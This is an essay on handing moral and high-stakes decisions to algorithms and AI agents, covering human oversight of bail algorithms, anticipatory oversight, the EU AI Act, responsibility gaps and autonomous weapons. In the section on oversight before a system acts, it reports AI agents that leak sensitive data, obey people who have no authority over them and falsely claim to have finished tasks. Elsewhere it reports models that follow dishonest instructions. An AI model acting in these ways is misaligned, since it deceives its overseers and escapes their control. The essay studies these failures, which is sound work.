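Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested whether an algorithm could predict defendants' behavior better than judges in New York City. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers compared judges who saw similar defendants but differed in leniency. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behavior was on record, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the overall jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. In one simulation,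 the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

That comparison was between the algorithm and judges working alone. A defender of human oversight could reply that it is best to use both, with the algorithm advising and the judge correcting its mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this on 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Between 2016 and 2020, the judges received a risk score for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain. They overruled 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

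A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both predict it equally well. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 83% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers estimated what they would have done if released. To do this, they looked at how misconduct varied with release rates across judges and extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

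The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, so for every 1,000 people released, about 24 more missed court or were rearrested. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% could have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

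The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even with about 600 cases per judge. A court that wanted only its best judges to overrule the algorithm would have to find them some other way. Otherwise, it would have to train all its judges to use the information that helps. Few organizations have better data on their reviewers than this, so the advice to keep a skilled human in the loop is hard to follow.

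I think the study is strong evidence against assuming that overrides make decisions more accurate, but it does not settle whether judges should make the final decision. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on where the police patrol, so the study's measure of misconduct can reflect police biases. People may also value a hearing before someone who can listen and answer, regardless of its effect on accuracy. In this city, though, judges usually decided before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked no questions.

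Besides inattention, people may agree with a machine because its advice protects them from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change how much blame a judge risks. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime, but a judge who ignores advice to detain cannot. Warning judges about automation bias would not change this, because a judge may read the file carefully and still prefer the decision that is easier to defend.

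### Green's case against relying on a human reviewer

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a person is nominally in charge. This creates a false sense of security, and vendors and agencies can avoid accountability by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

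Michigan's unemployment system fits this description. People took part in thousands of its wrong fraud findings, and a policy requiring only that a person take part would have allowed all of them.

Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process. For example, an agency that wanted a caseworker to check every fraud accusation would first have to test how many false accusations caseworkers catch.

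The bail study supports Green's view of what people can do. But if most judges make the algorithm's decisions worse, a government could conclude that it should keep the algorithm and remove the judges. Under Green's proposal, that conclusion can be challenged only at the first stage, when deciding whether to use the algorithm at all, and accuracy alone may not settle that decision.

I also trust a requirement for evidence more than one for public approval. An elected Australian government announced the Robodebt measure in its budget and defended it for years. Voters who disliked welfare fraud might well have approved it. A requirement to show that calculating debts from averaged income gave correct amounts would have been much harder to meet.

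### Tracking and tracing

If a person who approves everything has no real control, control must consist of something else. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account in 2018 under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, set out its two conditions:

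- *Tracking.* The system's behavior responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If those reasons were different, the system would act differently.
- *Tracing.* At least one person involved in designing or running the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve a decision. In the earlier crash example, doubling the weight given to people outside the car makes it brake instead of swerve. The car therefore tracks that value, although nobody intervenes. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial would probably sign it whatever the patient's file contained. A person approves that decision, but it does not track the medical reasons the doctor is there to consider.

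Whether a system is under meaningful human control depends largely on whose reasons it responds to, and which ones. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio separate reasons close to an action, such as braking for this pedestrian, from more distant ones, such as a plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A car can respond perfectly to traffic and still drive in a way that defeats the plan. Herman Veluwenkamp adds that the system should respond to considerations that actually count for or against an action, not just whatever motivates the person in charge. Otherwise, software that found gambling addicts for a casino would be under meaningful control as long as it did what the casino wanted.

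Veluwenkamp's amendment seems right to me, but people disagree about which considerations really count, so they will also disagree about whether a system is under control. A version based only on the owner's wishes would be easier to test, but it wouldn't show whether the system responds to the considerations that really count.

When a decision is delegated because of its computational complexity, tracing is the more practical condition to meet. A transplant surgeon can't repeat the computer's search, but can meet the condition by understanding what the objective function rewards, what it leaves out, and when to distrust the result. An employee of any rank who knows only which button to press does not meet it.

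### Oversight before the system acts

Baum and colleagues argue that people can best make an AI agent track their more distant reasons by stating those reasons before it starts. They call this anticipatory oversight, which is a developed form of advance oversight. Their example is a secretary agent that sorts a professor's messages, drafts replies, and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If it handled 40 items an hour and the professor spent a minute checking each, she would spend 40 minutes of every hour checking, and delegating the work would save her little time.

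Checking messages one at a time would also miss the most important mistakes, which appear only across several decisions. The agent reasonably declines one student's request because the slot is taken and another's because it came at short notice. But by the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are students, because they tend to ask late, and the professor considers supervising them one of her main duties. Similarly, it may forward an unpublished manuscript to several colleagues, with a decent reason each time, until the confidential work has circulated widely.

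To prevent this, the professor writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content:

- the purposes of the job and which comes first when they conflict
- limits on what the agent may do, such as whom it may send documents to
- considerations for cases the rules don't settle, such as her duty to students
- conditions for calling her, such as an unfamiliar kind of request or a pattern that has begun to drift.

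The agent works within the agenda, and she then inspects what it did and revises the agenda. A weekly table showing that it declined 12 of 15 students and 6 of 30 journalists would let her see in seconds a pattern that was hard to spot across hundreds of separate messages. Baum and colleagues expect this cycle to continue indefinitely, because people often discover what they care about only when they see it neglected.

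That is realistic, but it is also the main weakness of advance oversight. The professor learns from the first week's mistakes only after some students have missed their meetings. Such mistakes do little harm in an office but can do terrible harm elsewhere. Britain's liver scheme went through the same cycle, which disadvantaged young patients. Where early mistakes could kill people, overseers have to learn as much as possible from simulations and old cases first.

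Calling a person also takes time and staff. A car about to crash has no time to call anyone, so it can use only a default action. On the service with 100 million decisions a day, a condition that applied to one case in a thousand would send 100,000 cases to people. At five minutes each, those cases would need about 1,200 reviewers on duty, so whoever sets the conditions has to consider how many reviewers are available.

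Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways the cycle can fail, which the table applies to the secretary.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The person states the agenda badly or leaves something out | The professor never mentions her duty to students |
| Translation | The system cannot turn the agenda into usable guidance | It reduces her duty to a rule about messages containing the word "thesis" |
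| Compliance | The agent does not act on the guidance | It forwards a confidential draft that it was told to keep private |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares its actions with the agenda | The professor skips the weekly review, or the logs are too long to read |

The professor has to correct a bad specification, while the supplier has to fix translation and compliance. Either could be at fault for a failed inspection. Rewriting the agenda will not help if the agent ignores it. Baum and colleagues add that the professor may owe the students an explanation even if she did nothing wrong.

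Current agents have a serious compliance problem. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Natalie Shapira and others in which agents disclosed sensitive information, obeyed people who had no authority over them, and reported finishing tasks they had not finished. False reports also undermine inspection, so an inspector needs records the agent cannot write or alter.

Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and nobody can yet provide it, people should postpone using them. They think the record suggests that present systems fall short. Their proposal therefore demands much more than better instructions. It counts less against narrow systems such as kidney exchange software, where people can already read the objective function, check the results and change the weights.

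### The illusion of control

An organization could produce the agenda, the inspection records and the list of revisions on schedule, and point to them whenever anyone complained, without changing what the system does. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and accept that their proposal is open to it. They reply that its requirements at least make the pretense identifiable, because a real agenda gives reasons, not just rules to tick off, and a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions.

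The idea of tracking gives the reply a test that an organization can't pass with paperwork alone. An auditor can change one instruction and see whether the system's behavior changes. The auditor can also plant violations in the records and count how many the inspectors find, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. If they find only 5%, then even an organization with complete files does not have oversight.

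A second limitation, which is harder to remove, is that Baum and colleagues' account covers only one person supervising one or more agents. They say that extending it to several supervisors or an institution would take further work. Yet insurers, car makers and welfare agencies make most of the decisions to which speed, magnitude and computational complexity apply. The professor who writes the agenda also reads the results and regrets losing touch with her students, whereas in a welfare agency one official writes the policy, another inspects the results, and the people who suffer from a bad rule do not work there. With Robodebt, tribunals found the mistake early, but for years nobody with the power to revise the rule acted on their findings.

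### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate, developers must enable these people to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely.

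The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities if it is disproportionate under the law.

Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias, since people can know about it and still follow a wrong suggestion. A regulator might go further and interpret the word "effectively" as a demand for evidence that overseers catch errors, as Green proposes, but the article sets no minimum rate. Baum and colleagues think advance oversight can help satisfy the requirement, because a person sets and revises an agent's agenda throughout the period of use. They leave open whether an organization that writes its own agenda could change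 a system enough to take on the developer's legal duties.

Several cases in this debate fall outside the article. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle rules. It covers AI that decides on welfare benefits or sorts emergency calls. But it is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not have applied to Robodebt's simple averaging.

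These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement is December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14. For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028.

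The EU's data protection law restricts decisions with serious effects that are based *solely* on automated processing, and often gives people a right to human intervention. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organizations to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign each result. It ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

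## Who answers for a delegated decision

People harmed by someone's bad decision usually know whom to ask for an explanation. If software made the decision, however, the official who chose to use it can say that she did not choose the outcome, and the developers can say that they did not foresee it. Few people think it makes sense to blame the software. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that no person can fairly be held responsible for because a machine made the choice.

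"Responsible" can mean that someone deserves blame, owes the victims an explanation, or owes them money. Someone can owe compensation even when nobody deserves blame, as when an insurer pays a pedestrian for an injury that was nobody's fault.

### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in 2004. With ordinary products, as Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, explains, we know how to divide responsibility. If you use a candle in the normal way and burn down your house, the fault is yours, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. Machines that learn upset this division:

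1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what it does in that case.
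4. Society will not give up such machines.

Some harms will therefore have nobody to answer for them. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns a building's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and errors are part of how the system learns.

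Matthias thinks people cannot supervise these machines, for reasons close to the three grounds for delegation. Some machines work too fast and handle too many variables, supervising others would cost too much, and tasks such as traffic control are too complicated for simpler programs that people could verify. The fourth premise is a version of the claim that there is no alternative. An organization that uses these reasons to justify delegation can therefore reuse them after something goes wrong to argue that nobody is to blame.

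Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war but rejects the fourth premise. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. The programmers are not to blame if they were careful and warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. The commander accepted a risk, as an officer who fires artillery does, but Sparrow thinks blaming the commander becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Since a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, Sparrow concludes that armies must not use such weapons. Sparrow also expects the growing speed of battle to push people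 out of these decisions, but sees this as a danger rather than a reason to delegate them.

Both arguments concern machines whose behavior people cannot predict. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons. Much of the software that settles moral decisions today is also fairly predictable. Anyone with access to a kidney exchange program can read its objective function, and Robodebt's averaging rule was simple arithmetic. Driving software and language models are more likely to leave a responsibility gap, because their developers cannot tell what a trained model will do by inspecting it.

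Even for those systems, the first premise may require too much control. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear responsibility. Yet courts still hold people responsible. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. Sparrow could reply that Lubanga's crime was using the children, not each killing they committed. Holding commanders responsible for using a weapon may be enough to make them more careful, but it is not enough for Sparrow, who thinks that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why.

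### What a lack of time, staff or computing power excuses

People are excused for failing to do what they could not do. A lack of time therefore excuses the occupant of a self-driving car, but not the company that designed it, which was under no such time pressure. A captain who switches on the ship's automatic guns with a minute's warning probably does the right thing, and so does not need an excuse. If the guns then hit an airliner, investigators can still ask who decided where the ship would sail and what the guns could fire at.

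A shortage of staff is an even weaker excuse. Suppose a platform's software reviews ten million accounts, and the company knows from tests that it wrongly closes one in 1,000. The company can't predict which users will be affected, but the expected number is 10,000. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 100, so the company can be almost certain that between 9,700 and 10,300 people will lose their accounts by mistake. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee against an error in any particular case. They don't, but a company that adopts a policy for ten million accounts is choosing the total number of errors. High volume makes that total easier to foresee, which weakens the excuse of ignorance.

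Nobody can predict from past error rates how many errors a hidden flaw will cause if it affects thousands of cases at once. The company's excuse then depends on whether it looked for such flaws. Matthias also accepts that supervision can be impossible "for economic reasons", but an owner who leaves a machine unsupervised to save money has chosen to do so and profits from that choice.

A transplant committee is not to blame for missing a better plan if the problem was too computationally complex for any available software to find that plan in time. The committee is still responsible for choosing a bad objective function, such as one that leaves out waiting time.

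The remaining responsibility gap covers only harm of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, caused by a system that was reasonable to use. This gap is much smaller than the one Matthias describes, though it may grow as people delegate more to less predictable systems.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, illustrates Di Nucci's view with hospital managers who let software divide the budget between treatments. If the result is bad, Di Nucci would hold them as responsible as if they had divided the money themselves. Danaher objects that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the delegated decision is not. For example, people take a dispute to an arbitrator precisely to separate their choice of arbitrator from the ruling. But software cannot take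 on an arbitrator's duty to defend the ruling when asked. The comparison therefore supports excusing the managers only if some other person has agreed to answer for what the software does.

### Answering without being at fault

People can owe an answer even when they have done nothing wrong. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a truck driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but we would be appalled if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the child's parents have a right to an answer. Under what Kiener calls strict moral answerability, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty beforehand to guard against harm of that kind. The driver could answer just by saying that he took every care and could not stop in time. Unlike strict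 liability in law, strict moral answerability does not require him to accept punishment or pay damages.

Kiener defends this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason for doing something does not disappear when we fail to do it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but didn't should take them tomorrow or at least apologize. Similarly, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians remains after the accident, and the next best thing he can do is face the parents.

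With AI, this reasoning produces too many responsible people instead of too few. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tires that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer for the crash, along with any testers, designers and regulators who contributed. One person's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too.

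Baum and colleagues apply this to AI agents and defend it against the philosopher David Shoemaker, who argues that nobody can answer for a harm they had no opportunity to prevent. They reply with a distinction taken from Kiener, between an opportunity at the moment of action and an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The professor whose agent handles her mail has only the earlier one, which they think is enough for her to answer for the harm. The distinction applies particularly well to the argument from speed, because a lack of time removes only the opportunity at the moment of action.

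A student the agent has cut off from supervision can therefore demand an answer, even if nobody can reconstruct why it declined each meeting. The professor might justify the pattern by showing that the other meetings mattered more. Or she might admit that her instructions were wrong but explain why she could not reasonably have known. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. If the agent ignored sound instructions, its supplier has to answer, and sometimes the professor and the supplier both do.

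This account ensures that there is somebody to ask in most cases, but it does not provide what Sparrow was looking for. Families of the bombed soldiers would want a trial, and an official's statement that everyone had taken proper care would not replace one. Having many people to ask can also be nearly as frustrating as having none. If thirty people at six companies each owe an explanation, each can truthfully describe a small part of what happened. Kiener suggests that it may be appropriate to ask those with greater responsibility first. It would be more practical to name in advance one organization that must answer first and collect the others' explanations.

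Assigning the duty beforehand also matters because Kiener's condition depends on it. If a hospital bought a triage program and asked nobody to watch for mistakes, every employee could say that it was someone else's job. Baum and colleagues' answer is that the organization itself has a duty to appoint a competent overseer.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Appointing an overseer can also misplace responsibility. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that people may blame someone who had little control over an automated system. The term compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

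In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking, replaced crews of two with a single operator, and done too little to keep operators alert. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

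Blaming Vasquez was reasonable, because watching the road was her job. But the company had given one person a monotonous task at which people predictably fail, and had removed a safeguard for when that happened. Only Vasquez was held criminally responsible.

The design of an interface can also change how responsible an overseer feels. Faas, Uth and colleagues (*Don't blame me*, 2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. The screen always showed six possible actions. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one of these, and a simulated AI system ruled out the rest as unsafe. In the final situation, every action led to a crash.

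Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The participants with one action did not hold the developer more responsible, so they left some of the responsibility unassigned.

Those with one action also made better decisions in the earlier situations, while cutting the options from six to two did not help. In this task, people felt least responsible under the arrangement that prevented the most crashes. A company could be tempted to add a second, useless option so that its operators felt responsible again. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their participants could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting everything could not save the drone. The experiment measured feelings about a simulated crash.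 A useless option could create a moral crumple zone by making operators feel responsible when they are not.

### Choices for which nobody should take the blame

Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. The argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral claims conflict and any decision leaves a serious claim unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them, however good her reasons. People cope by persuading themselves that the conflict was not real, by passing the choice to someone else, or by choosing and living with the guilt and blame.

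Passing the choice to another person shifts the burden to them. Facebook's moderators spare other users the worst material by looking at it themselves, which often harms their mental health. Danaher assumes that current machines do not suffer in this way, so delegating to them could relieve the doctor without burdening anyone else. But that relief is lost if we then blame the doctor for using the machine.

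Danaher accepts delegation only if the system is reliable and takes account of the competing claims, and only if people do not delegate so often that they lose the ability to make moral choices. An insurance fund could compensate anyone unexpectedly harmed by a delegated decision. More controversially, Danaher thinks an opaque system may sometimes be preferable, because a system that displays its trade-offs would return the burden to the people who chose them.

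That last step is hard to accept. A family whose father did not get the ventilator could not tell whether an opaque system had weighed his case properly or misread his age. A hospital can also spare the doctor by holding a lottery, or by publishing a rule that the doctor applies and the committee that wrote it answers for. Danaher accepts lotteries when the claims are evenly balanced but wants the reasons weighed in other cases. A published formula, like the one used to allocate livers in Britain, can weigh them openly. Patients were able to challenge how the British formula treated young people because they could find out how it worked.

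Danaher's argument is also a separate reason for delegating, since the doctor may have enough time and ability to choose. Delegating for this reason risks what Alan Rubel and colleagues call "agency laundering", in which people use a machine to obscure their own part in a harm. In their example, which Danaher discusses, Facebook's advertising system was found to have facilitated antisemitic targeting. The company promised changes but cited the system's complexity to deny responsibility. Yet it controlled the system, earned money from the advertisements and saved the cost of having people approve them. Danaher replies that nobody launders anything of value when a choice is truly tragic, and that organizations should openly establish whether it is before they delegate. That reply does not excuse Facebook, because refusing antisemitic advertising is not a tragic choice.

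### Why people hand decisions over

Experiments suggest that people delegate moral decisions even when none of the three grounds applies. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two studies with 5,639 participants in total. The default donation was $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, and the alternative was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could choose between them or delegate the choice, some to an AI system and others to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn the result. For the real decisions, the researchers paid out one donation in ten.

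| | Delegated when offered AI | Delegated when offered a person |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 17.0% | 6.75% |
| Second study, all decisions | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Second study, real donations only | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second study, hypothetical donations only | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Most people still chose for themselves, but more delegated when offered an AI than when offered a person, even though this was a single decision with no tight deadline or difficult calculation. This is surprising, because surveys generally find that people dislike machines making moral decisions. They may object less when the alternative is making a hard choice themselves. In the first study, 23.7% of those who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 9.8% of those who found it very easy.

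In the first study, 68 of about 400 participants delegated to AI, and 27 of about 400 in another group delegated to a person. Thirteen of the 68 and twelve of the 27 mentioned handing over responsibility. Thirty of the 68 said that the AI would decide better, but only one of the 27 gave that reason for choosing a person. The additional delegation to AI therefore came mostly from people who said it would decide better. Participants knew nothing about the system that could support this claim. It was a neural network trained to imitate participants who had made the choice themselves.

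Hüholt and Szech suspect that people talked themselves into this belief, and the second study tested the idea. Participants who could delegate to AI rated its ability at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and at 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI's ability at 2.47 in both cases. This pattern is consistent with people thinking more highly of a machine when they have a use for it. The difference is small, though, and participants may instead have assumed that researchers would build a better system if it was going to direct real money.

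People in these studies gained only relief by delegating, which makes the studies close to Danaher's tragic choices. Tontrup and Sprigman added a selfish motive in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so anyway, and they gave significantly less than the others. A comparison group had an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of seeing the AI as a responsible agent from the effect of using a computer.

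People chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and more generous people were more likely to do so, as were those who thought it bore more responsibility for the transfer. This is evidence against the possibility that selfish people were keener to involve it. Keeping the money probably troubled generous people more, so they had more to gain from sharing the responsibility.

Delegation can also make cheating easier. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025, people could earn more by overstating the die rolls they saw. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they could instead set a machine's general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie. In further experiments, people gave written instructions to human agents or language models. The models were far more likely than the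 humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

An official who tells software to maximize the debts it recovers is in much the same position as a participant who sets the goal to profit. Employees given that instruction might refuse or complain, and replacing them with software removes that obstacle. If advance oversight required the official to write down exactly which debts the software may claim, the official would find it harder to avoid knowing what the instruction meant.

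### Checking a claim of necessity

These findings make it unwise to accept an organization's word that it had to delegate. "There was no time", "there were too many cases" and "no person could have worked it out" are reasons for using a machine, but they are also convenient excuses. The people who offer them may be sincere, since someone who wants relief from a decision may come to believe that the machine is better at it. Delegating to a machine may also reduce blame. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2021 experiment by Till Feier and colleagues in which people punished decision-makers who had delegated to a machine less for a bad result than those who had delegated to a person.

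A claim can be true even when it suits whoever makes it. A carmaker that wants to avoid blame may also have software that brakes sooner than any driver, so the claim has to be judged by the evidence rather than the motive. Green would require evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm, and that requirement would also work here if it covered the number of cases and the cost of proper review. An agency that produces these figures only after a scandal has a strong incentive to choose the ones that excuse it.

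Another test is what the organization would do if delegation did not reduce its responsibility. Suppose the law treated every wrongful accusation of fraud by an agency's software as if a senior official had signed it. If the agency then found the money for human reviewers, the number of cases had never been the real obstacle. Its case for delegating would be much more credible if it kept the software because reviewers made more mistakes.

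Such a rule has to treat errors by software the same way as errors by people. If a hospital faced lawsuits whenever its matching program passed over a patient, but none when a coordinator did, it might go back to matching by hand to reduce complaints, even though fewer of its patients would then get kidneys.

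## Whether some decisions should stay human regardless

Most objections to delegation lose their force if a machine decides as well as a person would and some organization has agreed to answer for its mistakes. Some philosophers would still object that people owe one another a human decision when life or liberty is at stake, that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, that people need to practice moral judgment, or that nobody should take moral answers on trust.

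Each of these objections can be an absolute bar, which forbids delegating a decision whatever the benefit, or a *pro tanto* reason, which always counts against delegating but which other reasons may outweigh when the stakes are high enough. Someone who accepts the objections only as pro tanto reasons can approve of a delegation and still regret it.

### A decision-maker who bears the weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that letting a machine settle some cases would be an injustice even if human experts agreed with the result. Her main examples are judges and doctors, whose roles give them duties to particular people. The argument has three premises:

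1. Everyone has a claim to "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents.
2. When a decision puts someone's life, liberty or health at stake, this respect requires a decision-maker who understands what it will mean for that person and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. A machine cannot bear that weight, because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and does not share human vulnerability.

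This objection applies even to correct decisions, whereas a responsibility gap arises only when something goes wrong. On this view, a defendant who deserves a life sentence still has a claim to a judge who understands what the sentence means, and a judge who merely reads out the software's answer does not satisfy that claim.

Susienka also objects that a statistical prediction concerns people who resemble the defendant in certain respects, not the defendant. This objection is less convincing, since judges and doctors also generalize from earlier cases. A program that uses a fixed list of facts will miss an explanation that nobody thought to list, but a language model could read it.

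The best reply is that many human decision-makers do not bear the weight of their decisions either. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied usually decided before the hearing and typically asked no questions. A defendant before such a judge would lose little recognition if software took over. Susienka could answer that the court already wrongs these defendants and should give its judges more time. That is a good answer, but it means keeping a human judge is not enough.

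Susienka accepts that someone who has suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and she does not want to prevent that. She also concedes that delegation may sometimes be the best option all things considered, so her reason for keeping a decision human can be outweighed. She would leave public debate to settle which decisions carry a right to a human decision-maker.

### The bar on lethal force

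In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that machines should never be allowed to decide to kill. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make such decisions acceptably from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. In his view, the laws of war require a person to judge that a target is legitimate and that the harm to civilians is not excessive. He argues that this is a duty to deliberate, which a calculation cannot fulfill, so a person must make an informed decision about each use of lethal force, however well a machine might perform.

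He thinks judgment is necessary, for example, to decide whether a civilian has joined the fighting. Civilians lose their legal protection only if their act is likely to do enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A soldier who sees a farmer fire at armed men has to work out whether the farmer is joining a battle or defending his family from robbers.

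Asaro also requires the person to have enough time, training and information. The 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described would not meet his standard, although a person approved each target.

MacIntosh (2017) replies that sending a robot is much like sending a soldier, a police officer or a lawyer. In each case we rely on an agent we don't directly control, and law and morality already have rules for doing so. But a soldier can see that the target is surrendering and refuse to fire. If a commander sends a robot instead, the commander's judgment may be the only human one involved, and it was formed before the robot found anyone.

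Critics of autonomous weapons often appeal to the dignity of the people targeted. Human Rights Watch, for example, objects that these weapons reduce people to data points. But a gunner who shells a set of map coordinates may know even less about the people there, and few want to ban artillery for that reason. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, suggests a better way to distinguish the two. Soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only for attacks by other people, who can understand the value of the lives they take. On this view, a state that sends a machine instead breaks an implicit agreement between soldiers and disrespects those on the other side.

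However, no soldier has agreed to these terms, so the argument depends on what soldiers could reasonably accept. If machines were much less likely to shoot people who were surrendering, many soldiers might prefer to face machines. The argument is stronger if machines and people do equally well, because soldiers would then gain nothing by accepting machines.

### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two arguments against autonomous weapons. The first is that moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules, so no one can program it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) replies that a machine might learn to judge from examples instead. The first argument would also lose most of its practical importance if machines decided as well as people.

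Their second argument allows for that possibility. It starts from the traditional view that people who fight in a war must have the right intentions. A machine has no attitudes toward the reasons that justify a killing, so it cannot kill for those reasons. Something is therefore wrong with letting it kill, even if it attacks only the people a good soldier would attack.

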